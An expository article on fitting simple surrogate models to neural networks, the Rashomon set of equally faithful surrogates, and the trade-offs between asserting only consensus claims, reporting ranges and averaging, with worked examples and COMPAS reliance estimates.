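# Drawing conclusions only from what all equally faithful surrogate models share

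## Why one network has many equally faithful surrogates

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simpler model that people fit to a neural network and use to explain it. A network computes its output from a very large number of learned weights, and inspecting them one by one rarely shows why a given input led to a given output. A surrogate such as a decision tree with a dozen branches, or a weighted sum of a few inputs, is small enough to read in full. If it reproduces the network's outputs closely enough, people infer from its structure which inputs matter to the network, which one matters most, and which ones push the output down.

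One network usually has many surrogates that match it about equally well but differ on the points the reader cares about. A cautious response is to assert about the network only what holds for every surrogate that matches it well enough. Other people would report the full range of the surrogates' answers, average them, or look for reasons to rule out most of the candidates. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on why the network has so many surrogates.

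### Fitting a surrogate and scoring it

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) gives the standard set-up. Given a complex model $f$ and a class $G$ of models simple enough to read, such as linear models, decision trees or decision rules, the task is to find the $g$ in $G$ whose behaviour is closest to that of $f$. The class $G$ is the surrogate family. The surrogate's training labels are the network's outputs, instead of the real outcomes used in ordinary model fitting.

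*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a trained network with a decision tree. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's classifications, then grows the tree node by node, always expanding the node where it estimates there is the most fidelity to gain. The estimate is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network still differ. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and run the network on them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split and stopped at 15 internal nodes.

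Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how closely the surrogate matches the network. For classifiers, Craven and Shavlik defined it as the percentage of test examples to which the tree and the network assign the same class. Their trees scored 95.9% on congressional voting records, 94.1% on heart disease, and 92.4% and 85.7% on two DNA tasks.

For a network with a numerical output, fidelity is usually scored with R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between the two outputs to the variance of the network's output. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, scored linear surrogates this way. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a plain linear regression on the costs. Fidelity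 measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, so a surrogate can score high and still predict the actual costs poorly.

Any such score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes surrogates that agree with the model on a finite set of examples, such as TREPAN's trees, from surrogates that match it on every input in the domain. Exact surrogates exist for some models, but deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is already NP-hard (no known method is efficient in the worst case). When the model is a large network and the surrogate is small enough to read, exact equivalence is usually unattainable because the surrogate lacks the capacity. The analyst therefore has to accept some mismatch, and the tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is the largest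 mismatch at which a surrogate still counts as faithful enough.

### Two inputs, two opposite rankings

A toy example is a network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ from its two inputs. Each input has mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. The surrogate family consists of all weighted sums $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$.

Write $d_1 = w_1 - 1$ and $d_2 = w_2 - 1$ for the errors in the two weights. The surrogate's output minus the network's is $d_1 x_1 + d_2 x_2$, and the mean square of that is

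$$M = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 1.8\,d_1 d_2,$$

where 1.8 is twice the correlation. With weights (1.3, 0.7) the errors are +0.3 and −0.3, so $M = 0.09 + 0.09 - 0.162 = 0.018$. Swapping the weights changes nothing. The variance of the network's output is $1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8$, which puts R² at $1 - 0.018/3.8$, or about 0.995, for both.

| Surrogate weights | Mean squared mismatch | R² | Input with the larger weight |
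|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 1 | neither |
| (1.3, 0.7) | 0.018 | 0.995 | $x_1$ |
| (0.7, 1.3) | 0.018 | 0.995 | $x_2$ |
| (1.3, 1.3) | 0.342 | 0.91 | neither |

The two middle surrogates tie at a nearly perfect score, although one gives $x_1$ almost twice the weight of $x_2$ and the other does the reverse. Both score well because the product term in the formula is negative when the two errors have opposite signs. It then cancels most of the mismatch, since too much of one input makes up for too little of its near-copy. Errors of the same size in the same direction don't cancel this way, so weights of (1.3, 1.3) produce a mismatch nineteen times as large.

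The same is true beyond toy networks. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) pointed out in *How do I fool you?* that when inputs are correlated, an explanation can match a model closely while using entirely different inputs. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes, as a drawback of surrogates, that one black box can yield several decision trees with different structures. This can happen even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when two yes-or-no inputs are both "yes". A tree can test either input first and reproduce the network exactly, so anyone who takes the first input tested to be the most important will reach a different conclusion depending on which tree they see.

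Choosing the best surrogate, (1.0, 1.0), works in the two-input example only because the network is itself a weighted sum and so belongs to the surrogate family. Most real networks don't belong to the families that people can read, so even the best small tree is wrong somewhere. A lead of a tenth of a percentage point, in one score on one set of inputs, seems a weak reason to believe its ranking over the runner-up's.

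### Many models of the data, many surrogates of one network

The name for this situation comes from statistics, where it had a slightly different meaning. Breiman (2001) took it from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened. He used "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different models in a class often have about the same minimum error. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three such equations as an example. No variable appears in all three, and the only one that appears in two has a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. He found the same effect in neural networks. When he trained a small one 100 times on simple three-dimensional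 data, from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, formalized the observation by defining the Rashomon set. Given a class of models and a reference model, the set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the reference.

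In this original sense, the competing models are all attempts to describe the same data. The effect also occurs in current networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that random starting weights and the order of the training data typically lead to distinct networks with nearly identical performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, and that another training run could have produced a network with quite different internals. This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to learn about the data. It has much less force for someone who wants to understand the particular network a bank uses to approve loans, because that network's outputs decide the loans even if its selection was arbitrary.

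For that second kind of inquiry the network stays fixed and only the surrogates vary. Let $M(g)$ be the mismatch between surrogate $g$ and the network. The Rashomon set is then

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, g \in G : M(g) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) studied such a set, the high-fidelity explanations of a single black box, and observed that its members can differ widely in how fair they make the black box look. Fisher and colleagues had also come close to this idea when they fitted models to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, to learn how far it might rely on race and sex. They had only its published scores and could not run it on new cases. The definition above differs slightly because it measures tolerance from zero rather than from a reference model. Zero makes sense for surrogates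 because it means a perfect match, whereas with noisy data nobody knows in advance how low the error can go.

The main difference between fitting models to data and fitting surrogates to a network is that the network has no noise. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, but a fixed network returns the same number for the same record every time, unless its output is deliberately randomised. Equally faithful surrogates can still disagree without noise, as in the two-input example, which has none and still produces two opposite rankings. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise causes the Rashomon effect in data. Noisy outcomes make the loss more variable, so models generalise worse and the analyst moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction are about equally good. Rudin adds that the effect may be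 weaker where there is no noise. But people who fit surrogates choose a simpler class even without noise, because they want a model they can read.

A data set is finite, but anyone with access to a network can also run it on as many new inputs as their resources allow. There is some evidence that more samples help. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared well-performing models on five public data sets and found that explanations of the models varied a lot below 128 examples but gradually converged as the sample grew. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which fits trees to a black box by actively sampling new inputs, has a theorem suggesting that the trees become more stable with more samples. So perhaps enough queries would reduce the Rashomon set to a single member.

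More queries would not distinguish the two surrogates if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Each surrogate's exact average distance from the network over that distribution is 0.018, and more queries would let the analyst estimate that same figure more precisely. More sampling can also stabilise the result of one fitting procedure, but this reproducibility does not rule out the other surrogates within the tolerance.

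Inputs from a different distribution can reveal how the surrogates differ from the network. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ the network outputs 0, while the two surrogates output 0.6 and −0.6, so a single query is enough to show that neither matches it. With a correlation of 0.9, such inputs almost never occur, so they hardly affect the average mismatch. If the inputs were uncorrelated, each surrogate would have a mismatch of 0.18 and an R² of about 0.91. The analyst has to decide whether a surrogate should match the network on inputs that practically never occur, but the choice is sometimes built into the software, where it is easy to miss. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it generates inputs, so it fits its trees partly to combinations that the real data may never contain.

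### The consensus rule and its rivals

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) summarised the cautious response in *Partial Order in Chaos* as "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree", meaning models fitted to the same data. For the surrogates of one network, the rule is to assert a statement about the network only if it holds for every surrogate in the Rashomon set. Such a statement is an invariant, and asserting it of the network on that basis makes it a consensus claim. Where surrogates in the set disagree, the analyst abstains. The set includes surrogates that nobody has fitted, so agreement between two surrogates can never establish an invariant, although disagreement between them is enough to refute one.

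With a tolerance of 0.018 in the two-input example, the claim "$x_1$ has more weight than $x_2$" fails. "Both inputs push the output up" passes, because a surrogate with a zero or negative weight on either input has an error of at least 0.19, more than ten times the tolerance. "The two inputs have equal weight" fails even though it is true of the network, so the rule rejects some true claims. But every invariant here must be true of the network, because the network is itself in the set. This guarantee doesn't hold if the surrogate family is too simple to contain the network.

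Fisher and colleagues would instead report a range, giving the least and the most that any well-performing model relies on an input. Other researchers average over the models or over their rankings of the inputs, and the average of the two surrogates above happens to be exactly right. An analyst can also refit the surrogate on many resampled sets of inputs and keep the findings that recur. Or the analyst can try to narrow the set of surrogates, using further tests such as the query at (1, −1) or other grounds for preferring some of them. If several remain, the analyst can accept that the network has several good explanations.

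These responses differ partly over the tolerance. Raising it widens the range of weights in the set, which can remove invariants but never add them. Agreement may also come from the family of surrogates rather than the network. For example, weighted sums all agree that the inputs do not interact, whatever the network does. Researchers also have to find out empirically what explanations of real networks share. They have found many rival circuits (subsets of a network's components proposed as responsible for a behaviour) for a single behaviour. Philosophers of science have a more general doubt about whether agreement among models that are all wrong somewhere is evidence of anything. Anyone who wants to call a network safe because of a consensus claim also has to ask whether the claim covers the rare inputs on which the network might do harm, since those inputs count for little in an average.

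## The case for asserting only what all faithful models agree on

Laberge and colleagues gave the consensus rule its most detailed treatment. They collected the statements on which all good models agree, rather than trying to reduce the models' disagreement, and worked out what kind of explanation those statements form together. They studied alternative models of data, but most of the mathematics also applies to surrogates of a single network.

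### Three kinds of statement

The statements concern attributions, which are numbers saying how much each input contributed to an output. Attributions divide up the gap, which is the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output over a reference set of cases. If a loan applicant scores 12 points above average, the gap is +12, and the attributions divide those 12 points among income, age, debt and other inputs, some of which can have negative attributions.

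Write $\phi_i(g, x)$ for the attribution that surrogate $g$ gives to input $i$ in case $x$. Laberge and colleagues consider three kinds of statement:

- The gap is positive, or it is negative. (This applicant scores above average.)
- The attribution $\phi_i(g,x)$ is positive, or it is negative. (Income raised this applicant's score.)
- Input $i$ matters no more than input $j$, meaning $|\phi_i(g,x)| \le |\phi_j(g,x)|$. (Age moved the score by no more than income did, in whichever direction.)

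Each of these statements is either true or false of a given surrogate, so the consensus rule applies to it directly. Laberge and colleagues also apply the rule to global importance, which measures how much an input matters across all the data rather than in a single case.

### Why unanimity gives a partial order

A single surrogate ranks all the inputs from least to most important. Keeping only the comparisons that every surrogate agrees on may leave some pairs of inputs unranked, but the remaining comparisons can still be chained together, which is what makes a ranking useful. For example, if age matters no more than income in every surrogate, and income no more than debt, then age matters no more than debt in every surrogate, because each surrogate measures importance with ordinary numbers.

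What goes missing is the guarantee that any two inputs can be compared. If one faithful surrogate puts debt above savings and another puts savings above debt, the rule asserts neither. An ordering in which relations chain together but some pairs stay open is a partial order, and the open pairs are incomparable. (Strictly, two inputs with identical attributions in every surrogate have to share one place in the order.)

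Majority voting does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose three surrogates rank features from most to least important as age, income, debt; income, debt, age; and debt, age, income. Two of the three put age above income, two put income above debt, and two put debt above age, so the majority relations form a cycle. A stricter threshold can prevent the cycle but still does not guarantee transitivity. If 90% of surrogates put age above income and 90% put income above debt, as few as 80% may put age above debt. An analyst with a 90% threshold would then have to assert that age ranks above income and income above debt, but not that age ranks above debt.

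Laberge and colleagues illustrate the rule with a toy problem and five neural networks that perform about equally well. Four of the networks agree on which of two inputs, $x_1$ or $x_2$, matters more to a prediction, but the fifth ranks them the other way, so the partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ incomparable. Adding more networks would not make them comparable. However, a sixth network might disagree with relations that all five share, so those relations are only candidates for invariants.

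### Incomparable inputs are not equally important ones

Reading an open pair as a tie is a mistake, at least if a tie means that the two inputs contribute the same amount. Laberge and colleagues encourage the idea of a tie in their introduction, where they suggest reading "incomparable" as "equivalently important".

Imagine a Rashomon set with only two surrogates and three inputs:

| | Size of attribution, $a$ | Size of attribution, $b$ | Size of attribution, $c$ |
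|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Surrogate 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both surrogates put $a$ below $c$, so that relation is an invariant. They disagree about the order of $a$ and $b$ and of $b$ and $c$, so those pairs are incomparable. Incomparability isn't transitive, so it can't mean equality. If it did, $a$ would equal $b$ and $b$ would equal $c$, so $a$ would equal $c$, which is false in both surrogates.

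"Equally important" is also a claim, and it has to pass the same test as any other. No surrogate in the table gives $b$ the same size of attribution as either of its neighbours, so telling a bank that $a$ and $b$ count equally would contradict every faithful surrogate it has. "Equivalent" could also be read more weakly, to mean only that the evidence gives no ground for ranking one above the other. That reading is harmless, but "incomparable" already expresses it.

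### Checking infinitely many surrogates at once

Most Rashomon sets are infinite, so nobody can check the members one at a time. Laberge and colleagues turn the check into an optimisation problem. To find out whether every surrogate gives an input a positive attribution, the analyst finds the surrogate that gives it the lowest one. If that attribution is positive, so are all the others. If it is negative, that surrogate is a counterexample. To compare two inputs that every surrogate gives positive attributions, the analyst minimises $\phi_j - \phi_i$ and checks whether the result is below zero.

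The difficulty is finding a true minimum, because if the search stops too early, the models can appear to agree when they don't. For additive models, a formula gives the exact answer.

An additive model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, with no interactions between them. If each curve is a weighted sum of fixed pieces, the whole model can be written as $g(x) = w^\top b(x)$, where the vector $b(x)$ holds the values of all the pieces at $x$ and $w$ holds their weights. Let $f$ be the target and $M(w)$ the mean squared mismatch with it, and let $\hat w$ be the weights with the lowest mismatch. Expanding the square around $\hat w$ gives

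$$M(w) = M(\hat w) + (w - \hat w)^\top A\,(w - \hat w),$$

where $A$ is the average of $b(x)\,b(x)^\top$ over the inputs. There is no term of first order because the slope of $M$ is zero at its minimum. The condition $M(w) \le \varepsilon$ then becomes

$$(w - \hat w)^\top A\,(w - \hat w) \le \varepsilon - M(\hat w).$$

This describes an ellipsoid centred on the best fit. Its size depends on the excess tolerance, $\varepsilon - M(\hat w)$, which is how much worse than the best fit a surrogate can be and still count as faithful. Its shape depends on $A$, and the ellipsoid is long in directions where a change in one weight makes up for a change in another.

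In an additive model, the attribution of an input is the height of its curve at the case in question minus the curve's average height. That is a weighted sum of the entries of $w$, so it has the form $c^\top w$ for some fixed vector $c$. The gap has this form as well, and so does the difference between two attributions. Now write each step away from the best fit as $w - \hat w = \sqrt{\varepsilon - M(\hat w)}\;A^{-1/2}u$. The ellipsoid consists of exactly the steps for which $u$ has length at most one. The resulting change in $c^\top w$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon - M(\hat w)}$ times the product of $A^{-1/2}c$ with $u$, and that product is largest when $u$ points the same way as $A^{-1/2}c$. The lowest and highest values in the whole Rashomon set are therefore

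$$c^\top \hat w \;\pm\; \sqrt{\varepsilon - M(\hat w)}\;\lVert A^{-1/2} c \rVert.$$

The first term is the best fit's answer. The norm at the end measures how far that answer can change with little loss of faithfulness. If the pieces are redundant, so that some change of weights leaves every output the same, $A$ has no inverse and the range can be infinite.

The network from the earlier example, $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 between its inputs, shows the formula at work. At the input (1, 1) the attributions are simply the two weights and the gap is their sum. With the same tolerance as before, 0.018, the results are:

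| Quantity at (1, 1) | Best fit | Norm | Range over the set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, $w_1 + w_2$ | 2 | 1.03 | 1.86 to 2.14 | positive |
| Attribution of $x_1$, $w_1$ | 1 | 2.29 | 0.69 to 1.31 | positive |
| Difference, $w_1 - w_2$ | 0 | 4.47 | −0.60 to 0.60 | abstain |

The surrogates agree closely on how much the two inputs together raise the output, less closely on how much each contributes, and not at all on which contributes more. The disagreement again arises because the inputs are correlated.

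Comparing two inputs requires calculating the range of the difference between their weights, because the separate ranges can mislead. Suppose the network computes $1.2x_1 + x_2$ and the correlation is −0.9 instead. At the same tolerance, the first weight ranges from 0.89 to 1.51 and the second from 0.69 to 1.31. These ranges overlap so much that a reader who saw only them would probably conclude that either weight could be larger. But the difference between the weights ranges only from 0.06 to 0.34. With this negative correlation, a faithful surrogate that raises one weight has to raise the other as well, so $x_1$ has the larger weight in every faithful surrogate.

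### House prices, reoffending scores and random forests

Laberge and colleagues applied additive models to house prices. For any house, the formula determines whether all the good models put its price above the average, which features they agree raised it, and which pairs of features they all rank in the same order. The computation is exact, and it covers models that no fitting procedure would have returned. The drawback is that none of the competing models can represent an interaction, such as a garage adding more to the price in a city than in the country, because they are all additive.

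Kernel ridge regression, used in the second case, is more flexible. It predicts the value of a new example from a weighted comparison with known examples, with a penalty that keeps the predictions smooth. The penalised error is still quadratic in the weights. Many attribution methods, including the widely used Shapley values, are linear in the model, so the attributions of a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. These two properties are enough to give a square-root formula of the same kind.

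Of their examples, this one comes closest to explaining a fixed system, because its target was COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Their models used 7 features, while COMPAS used 137. Two defendants who look identical on the 7 features can therefore receive different scores, because the models lack at least 130 of COMPAS's inputs. Even if COMPAS always returns the same score for the same 137 answers, the effect of the missing inputs looks like noise to anyone who fits a surrogate to it. The missing inputs also limit what agreement among the models can establish. Even if youth raised the predicted score in every good model, COMPAS might not use age directly and might instead rely on answers that young people tend to give.

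In the third case, the models are random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. Laberge and colleagues considered all forests made of at least 798 trees from a pool of 1,000. There are more than $10^{200}$ of these, but the check is easy because a forest's attribution is the average of its trees' attributions. The lowest attribution that any forest gives to an input can be found by sorting the 1,000 trees by their attributions and averaging the lowest 798, since adding another tree could only raise the average. To compare two inputs, the trees are sorted by the difference between the two attributions instead.

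Whether agreement is required among trees or among forests matters a lot here. Suppose 900 trees give an input an attribution of +1 and the other 100 give it −1. The forest with the lowest attribution includes all 100 negative trees and 698 of the others, and its attribution is still about +0.75. All the forests therefore agree that the attribution is positive, although a tenth of their trees give a negative one. With attributions of these sizes, the forests would still agree with up to 398 negative trees. Laberge and colleagues measure how informative the partial orders remain with a score they call utility, which was 0.54 for these forests.

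The structure of additive models, kernel models and forests drawn from a fixed pool makes the worst case computable. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes other families with tractable Rashomon sets, including sparse decision trees and rule lists, which software can enumerate. In principle, an analyst can therefore have a computer check whether every faithful small tree tests income.

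Neural networks are harder, as Laberge and colleagues acknowledge. A search over their weights can get stuck far from the true minimum, so failing to find a faithful model that contradicts a claim doesn't prove that none exists. This matters less for a surrogate that people are meant to read in full than for one that is itself a large network. Li, Barnard and Deng's *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* proposes a sampling method that should accept any reference model and any loss function, and return a small set of valid models with diverse attributions. Diversity is the right requirement for finding models that contradict a claim, because a thousand near-copies of one surrogate test it hardly better than one copy does.

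### Every relation that survives also survives averaging

Other researchers had already proposed averaging either the attributions of good models or the ranks that each model assigns. Laberge and colleagues prove (Proposition 6) that every relation in their partial order also holds in the rankings these methods produce.

To sketch the proof, suppose every surrogate gives positive attributions to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the attribution for $x_1$ is never larger. Then the average attribution for $x_1$ can't be larger either, whatever weights are used. Likewise, an input that never ranks above another in any model can't have the better average rank.

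Averaging attributions across surrogates can hide an influential input when the surrogates disagree on the sign of its attribution. Suppose two surrogates assign one input attributions of +3 and −3, and both assign another input +1. The first input's attribution is larger in magnitude in each surrogate, but its average is zero, so it ranks below the second. This cancellation cannot happen if the surrogates agree on the sign of each input's attribution.

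So someone who prefers averages has no reason to dispute any relation in the partial order, provided the average is taken over the same set of models. The two approaches differ only on the pairs that the partial order leaves unranked. An average ranks those too, but the resulting list doesn't distinguish rankings that every model supports from those that depend on how many models of each kind were averaged. The proposition doesn't show that the additional rankings are wrong, and in the two-input example the average was exactly right.

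### What changes when the target is a fixed network

A fixed network has no noise, so the best surrogate's mismatch $M(\hat w)$ arises entirely because the surrogate family is too simple to match the network more closely. An analyst who sets the tolerance without checking this mismatch may set it too low for any surrogate to meet. If the most faithful small tree has a mismatch of 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.04, the Rashomon set is empty. Every statement is then trivially true of all its members, so "income raises the score" and "income lowers the score" both count as invariants. The analyst therefore needs to find at least one surrogate that meets the tolerance before reporting any invariant.

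The analyst can also choose the inputs, which determine the matrix $A$. Suppose the network computes $1.5x_1 + x_2$. With a correlation of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.018, the difference between the weights is 0.5 plus or minus 0.6, so surrogates can disagree about which weight is larger. If the analyst queries the network on uncorrelated inputs, the same tolerance gives 0.5 plus or minus 0.19, and every surrogate gives $x_1$ the larger weight. Being able to choose inputs is an advantage over having a fixed data set, but it also means that two analysts can obtain different invariants from the same network because they required faithfulness on different inputs.

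Claims about a fixed network are also easier to judge, because the network itself determines whether they are true. When models compete to describe data, none of them is singled out as the one the invariants should be true of. If the network belongs to the surrogate family, the invariants must hold for it.

But someone who can run the network freely may not need surrogates for the kinds of statement that Laberge and colleagues study, because common attribution methods can compute or estimate the attribution of income directly from the network. Consensus is more useful when outsiders have only a list of published scores, as with COMPAS. It is also more useful for claims about structure, for example that the network treats income differently above and below some threshold, because people usually get such claims from a surrogate and have no simple formula for checking them against the network's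 weights.

### Reasoning with the claims that survive

The argument that relations chain applies far beyond rankings. If several statements hold in every surrogate, anything that follows logically from them does too. An analyst can therefore combine these invariants and draw conclusions without checking the conclusions against each surrogate. The invariants are also consistent with one another, as long as at least one surrogate exists, because every surrogate satisfies all of them.

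Statements that are each true of nearly all the surrogates may not all be true of any one surrogate. Suppose there are 1,000 surrogates and 1,000 statements, and a different statement is false for each surrogate. Each statement is then true of 999 surrogates, but the statements aren't all true of any surrogate, so asserting everything with 99.9% support would describe a model that isn't in the set.

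Every surrogate in the set can satisfy "A or B" even when they don't all satisfy A and don't all satisfy B. In the earlier example of the network $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, if the tolerance is raised to 0.2, the set includes the surrogate $1.9x_2$, which ignores $x_1$ and has a mismatch of 0.19 and an R² of 0.95. It also includes $1.9x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. So neither "$x_1$ matters" nor "$x_2$ matters" is an invariant. But "$x_1$ or $x_2$ matters" is true of every surrogate in the set, because a surrogate that ignored both inputs would have a mismatch of 3.8, nineteen times the tolerance.

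An analyst who checks the inputs one at a time will miss that every faithful surrogate uses $x_1$ or $x_2$. The results would show that some faithful surrogates do without $x_1$ and some do without $x_2$, which a careless reader could take to mean that the network uses neither. Knowing that at least one is always used can be more important. Suppose every faithful surrogate of a lending network relies on the applicant's postcode or surname, and a regulator forbids both as stand-ins for ethnicity. If the surrogates' agreement reflects the network, the regulator has grounds to object without knowing which of the two the network uses.

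### Whether abstention leaves too little to say

The obvious objection to the rule is that one disagreeing model can block a conclusion, however many others support it. Laberge and colleagues raise this objection, using the case of 999 models that agree and one that does not, but still defend perfect consensus.

Part of the answer is that the count of 999 has no clear meaning. There is no neutral way to count the members of an infinite Rashomon set, so the count depends on how the analyst found them. Suppose someone draws fresh inputs a thousand times and each time refits a linear surrogate to $x_1 + x_2$ by least squares. Every fit gives (1, 1), because the network has no noise and belongs to the surrogate family, so all thousand surrogates have equal weights. Yet the ellipsoid also contains infinitely many surrogates with unequal weights that are faithful to within 0.018. If the one surrogate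 that disagrees is absurd, the analyst can state what is absurd about it and exclude every surrogate with that fault, which at least lets other people dispute the reason.

Some evidence supports the worry that little will survive. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measured how far similarly accurate models agree when they rank features for understanding street scenes, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.32 for what the paper calls pair-based models and only 0.07 for graph neural networks. The pair-based models agreed somewhat more, at 0.40, on the cases they got right. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares Rashomon sets of sparse decision trees with sets that mix several model classes. Most of the trees gave one feature an importance either near zero or near one, so trees that performed about equally well disagreed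 on whether it hardly mattered or mattered more than almost anything else. An analyst who followed the consensus rule would have to say nothing about that feature's importance, which seems right.

Both results come from models fitted to data, and the partial order can contain relations even when W is low. Suppose many models rank 20 features, all of them put the same feature first, and they order the other 19 at random. W is then about 0.14, which looks like almost no agreement, yet the partial order still contains the 19 relations that identify the most important feature. W averages over all the pairs, while the consensus rule keeps each pair that every model orders the same way, so an explanation with a low W can still contain the fact a reader needs.

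Flexible surrogate families create a more serious problem. Take a surrogate that matches the network exactly, and change its output by 10 on a small patch of inputs around one applicant. If one input in a million falls in that patch, the change adds 0.0001 to the mean squared mismatch, far below a tolerance of 0.018. The altered surrogate stays in the Rashomon set and can contradict nearly anything the others share about that applicant, including whether the score is above average. Requiring surrogates to be more faithful on average doesn't prevent this. If the family is flexible enough to include such patches, the rule will allow almost no statements about a single case. The partial orders for individual houses and defendants therefore depend on using families too rigid to include such patches.

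## The case for reporting the full range of explanations

The consensus rule treats near agreement and total disagreement alike. Whether faithful surrogates' estimates of income's contribution to a loan score range from −0.1 to +5 points or from −5 to +5, the analyst can't claim that income raised the score. A loan officer would probably want to know which range it was. Reporting the whole range keeps that information, and people who favour this approach regard the disagreement itself as a finding, because it measures how much the evidence leaves open.

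### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on an input by shuffling it. Each case keeps its target and its other inputs but receives this input's value from another case chosen at random. If $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's average loss before the shuffle and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is its average loss afterwards, the model's reliance on the input is

$$MR(g) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(g)}{e_{\text{orig}}(g)}.$$

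A reliance of 1 means that shuffling made no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubled the loss. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance found anywhere in the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{g \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(g),\ \max_{g \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(g)\Big].$$

If the upper end of the range is close to 1, no good model relies much on the input. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies on it.

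The ratio behaves badly when the target is a network without noise. A surrogate that matches the network perfectly has an original loss of zero, so its reliance would require dividing by zero. Fisher and colleagues also consider the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$, which avoids this problem and equals 0 when shuffling has no effect. For the earlier network $x_1 + x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between its inputs, the differences are:

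| Surrogate weights | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (1.3, 0.7) | 3.30 | 1.02 |
| (0.7, 1.3) | 1.02 | 3.30 |

At the usual tolerance of 0.018, the two lopsided surrogates mark the ends of the range, so reliance on each input runs from 1.02 to 3.30. Every faithful surrogate relies on both inputs, but its reliance on each can differ more than threefold from another surrogate's.

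Part of that spread comes from the shuffling, which pairs high values of $x_1$ with low values of $x_2$ although such inputs almost never occur. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional measure that swaps values only between cases that match on the other inputs, so it removes only the information that the other inputs can't provide. If the two inputs are normally distributed, the conditional measure ranges from 0.26 to 0.50. Because the range depends on the measure, an analyst who reports a range also has to name the measure.

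### How far COMPAS could depend on race and sex

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fitted flexible kernel models to the scores of 500 defendants and calculated the ranges on the other 2,873, allowing models a loss up to about 10% above a reference model's. They shuffled race and sex together as one group, and age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as another.

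| Inputs shuffled | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the reference model's loss by only 9%, but another good model might rely on them more. Across the whole set of good models, the increase is at most 56%. This range doesn't overlap the range for age, priors and the charge, so in this sample, every good model relies more on those three than on race and sex. The 95% intervals, which account for the sampling of defendants, overlap slightly, though.

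To draw a conclusion about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. This assumption is weaker than assuming that COMPAS belongs to the class, but they can't test it without access to COMPAS. In simulations, they fitted straight-line models to an increasingly curved target. Up to moderate curvature, their intervals contained the target's true reliance at least as often as intended. Beyond that, the intervals contained it less often than intended, and larger samples generally made the problem worse. The figure of 3.61 is partly an artefact of the penalty that keeps their models smooth, because the penalty stops any model in the class, good or bad, from going higher. COMPAS could therefore rely on age, priors and the charge more than the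 range suggests.

Reporting a range is similar to applying the consensus rule, because each end of the range gives an invariant, a statement true of every model in the set. One example is "shuffling race and sex raises the loss by at most 56%." The statement "income raised the score" is an invariant exactly when the range of income's attribution lies entirely above zero. The two approaches differ only when a range extends to both sides of a threshold that somebody cares about. The consensus rule then allows no claim about which side the value is on, but the range still shows how far the values extend on each side.

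### Trade-offs that separate intervals hide

Reliance on $x_1$ and reliance on $x_2$ each range from 1.02 to 3.30 across the faithful surrogates, but no faithful surrogate relies lightly on both, because one near the bottom of either range is near the top of the other. A reader couldn't infer this from the two ranges alone.

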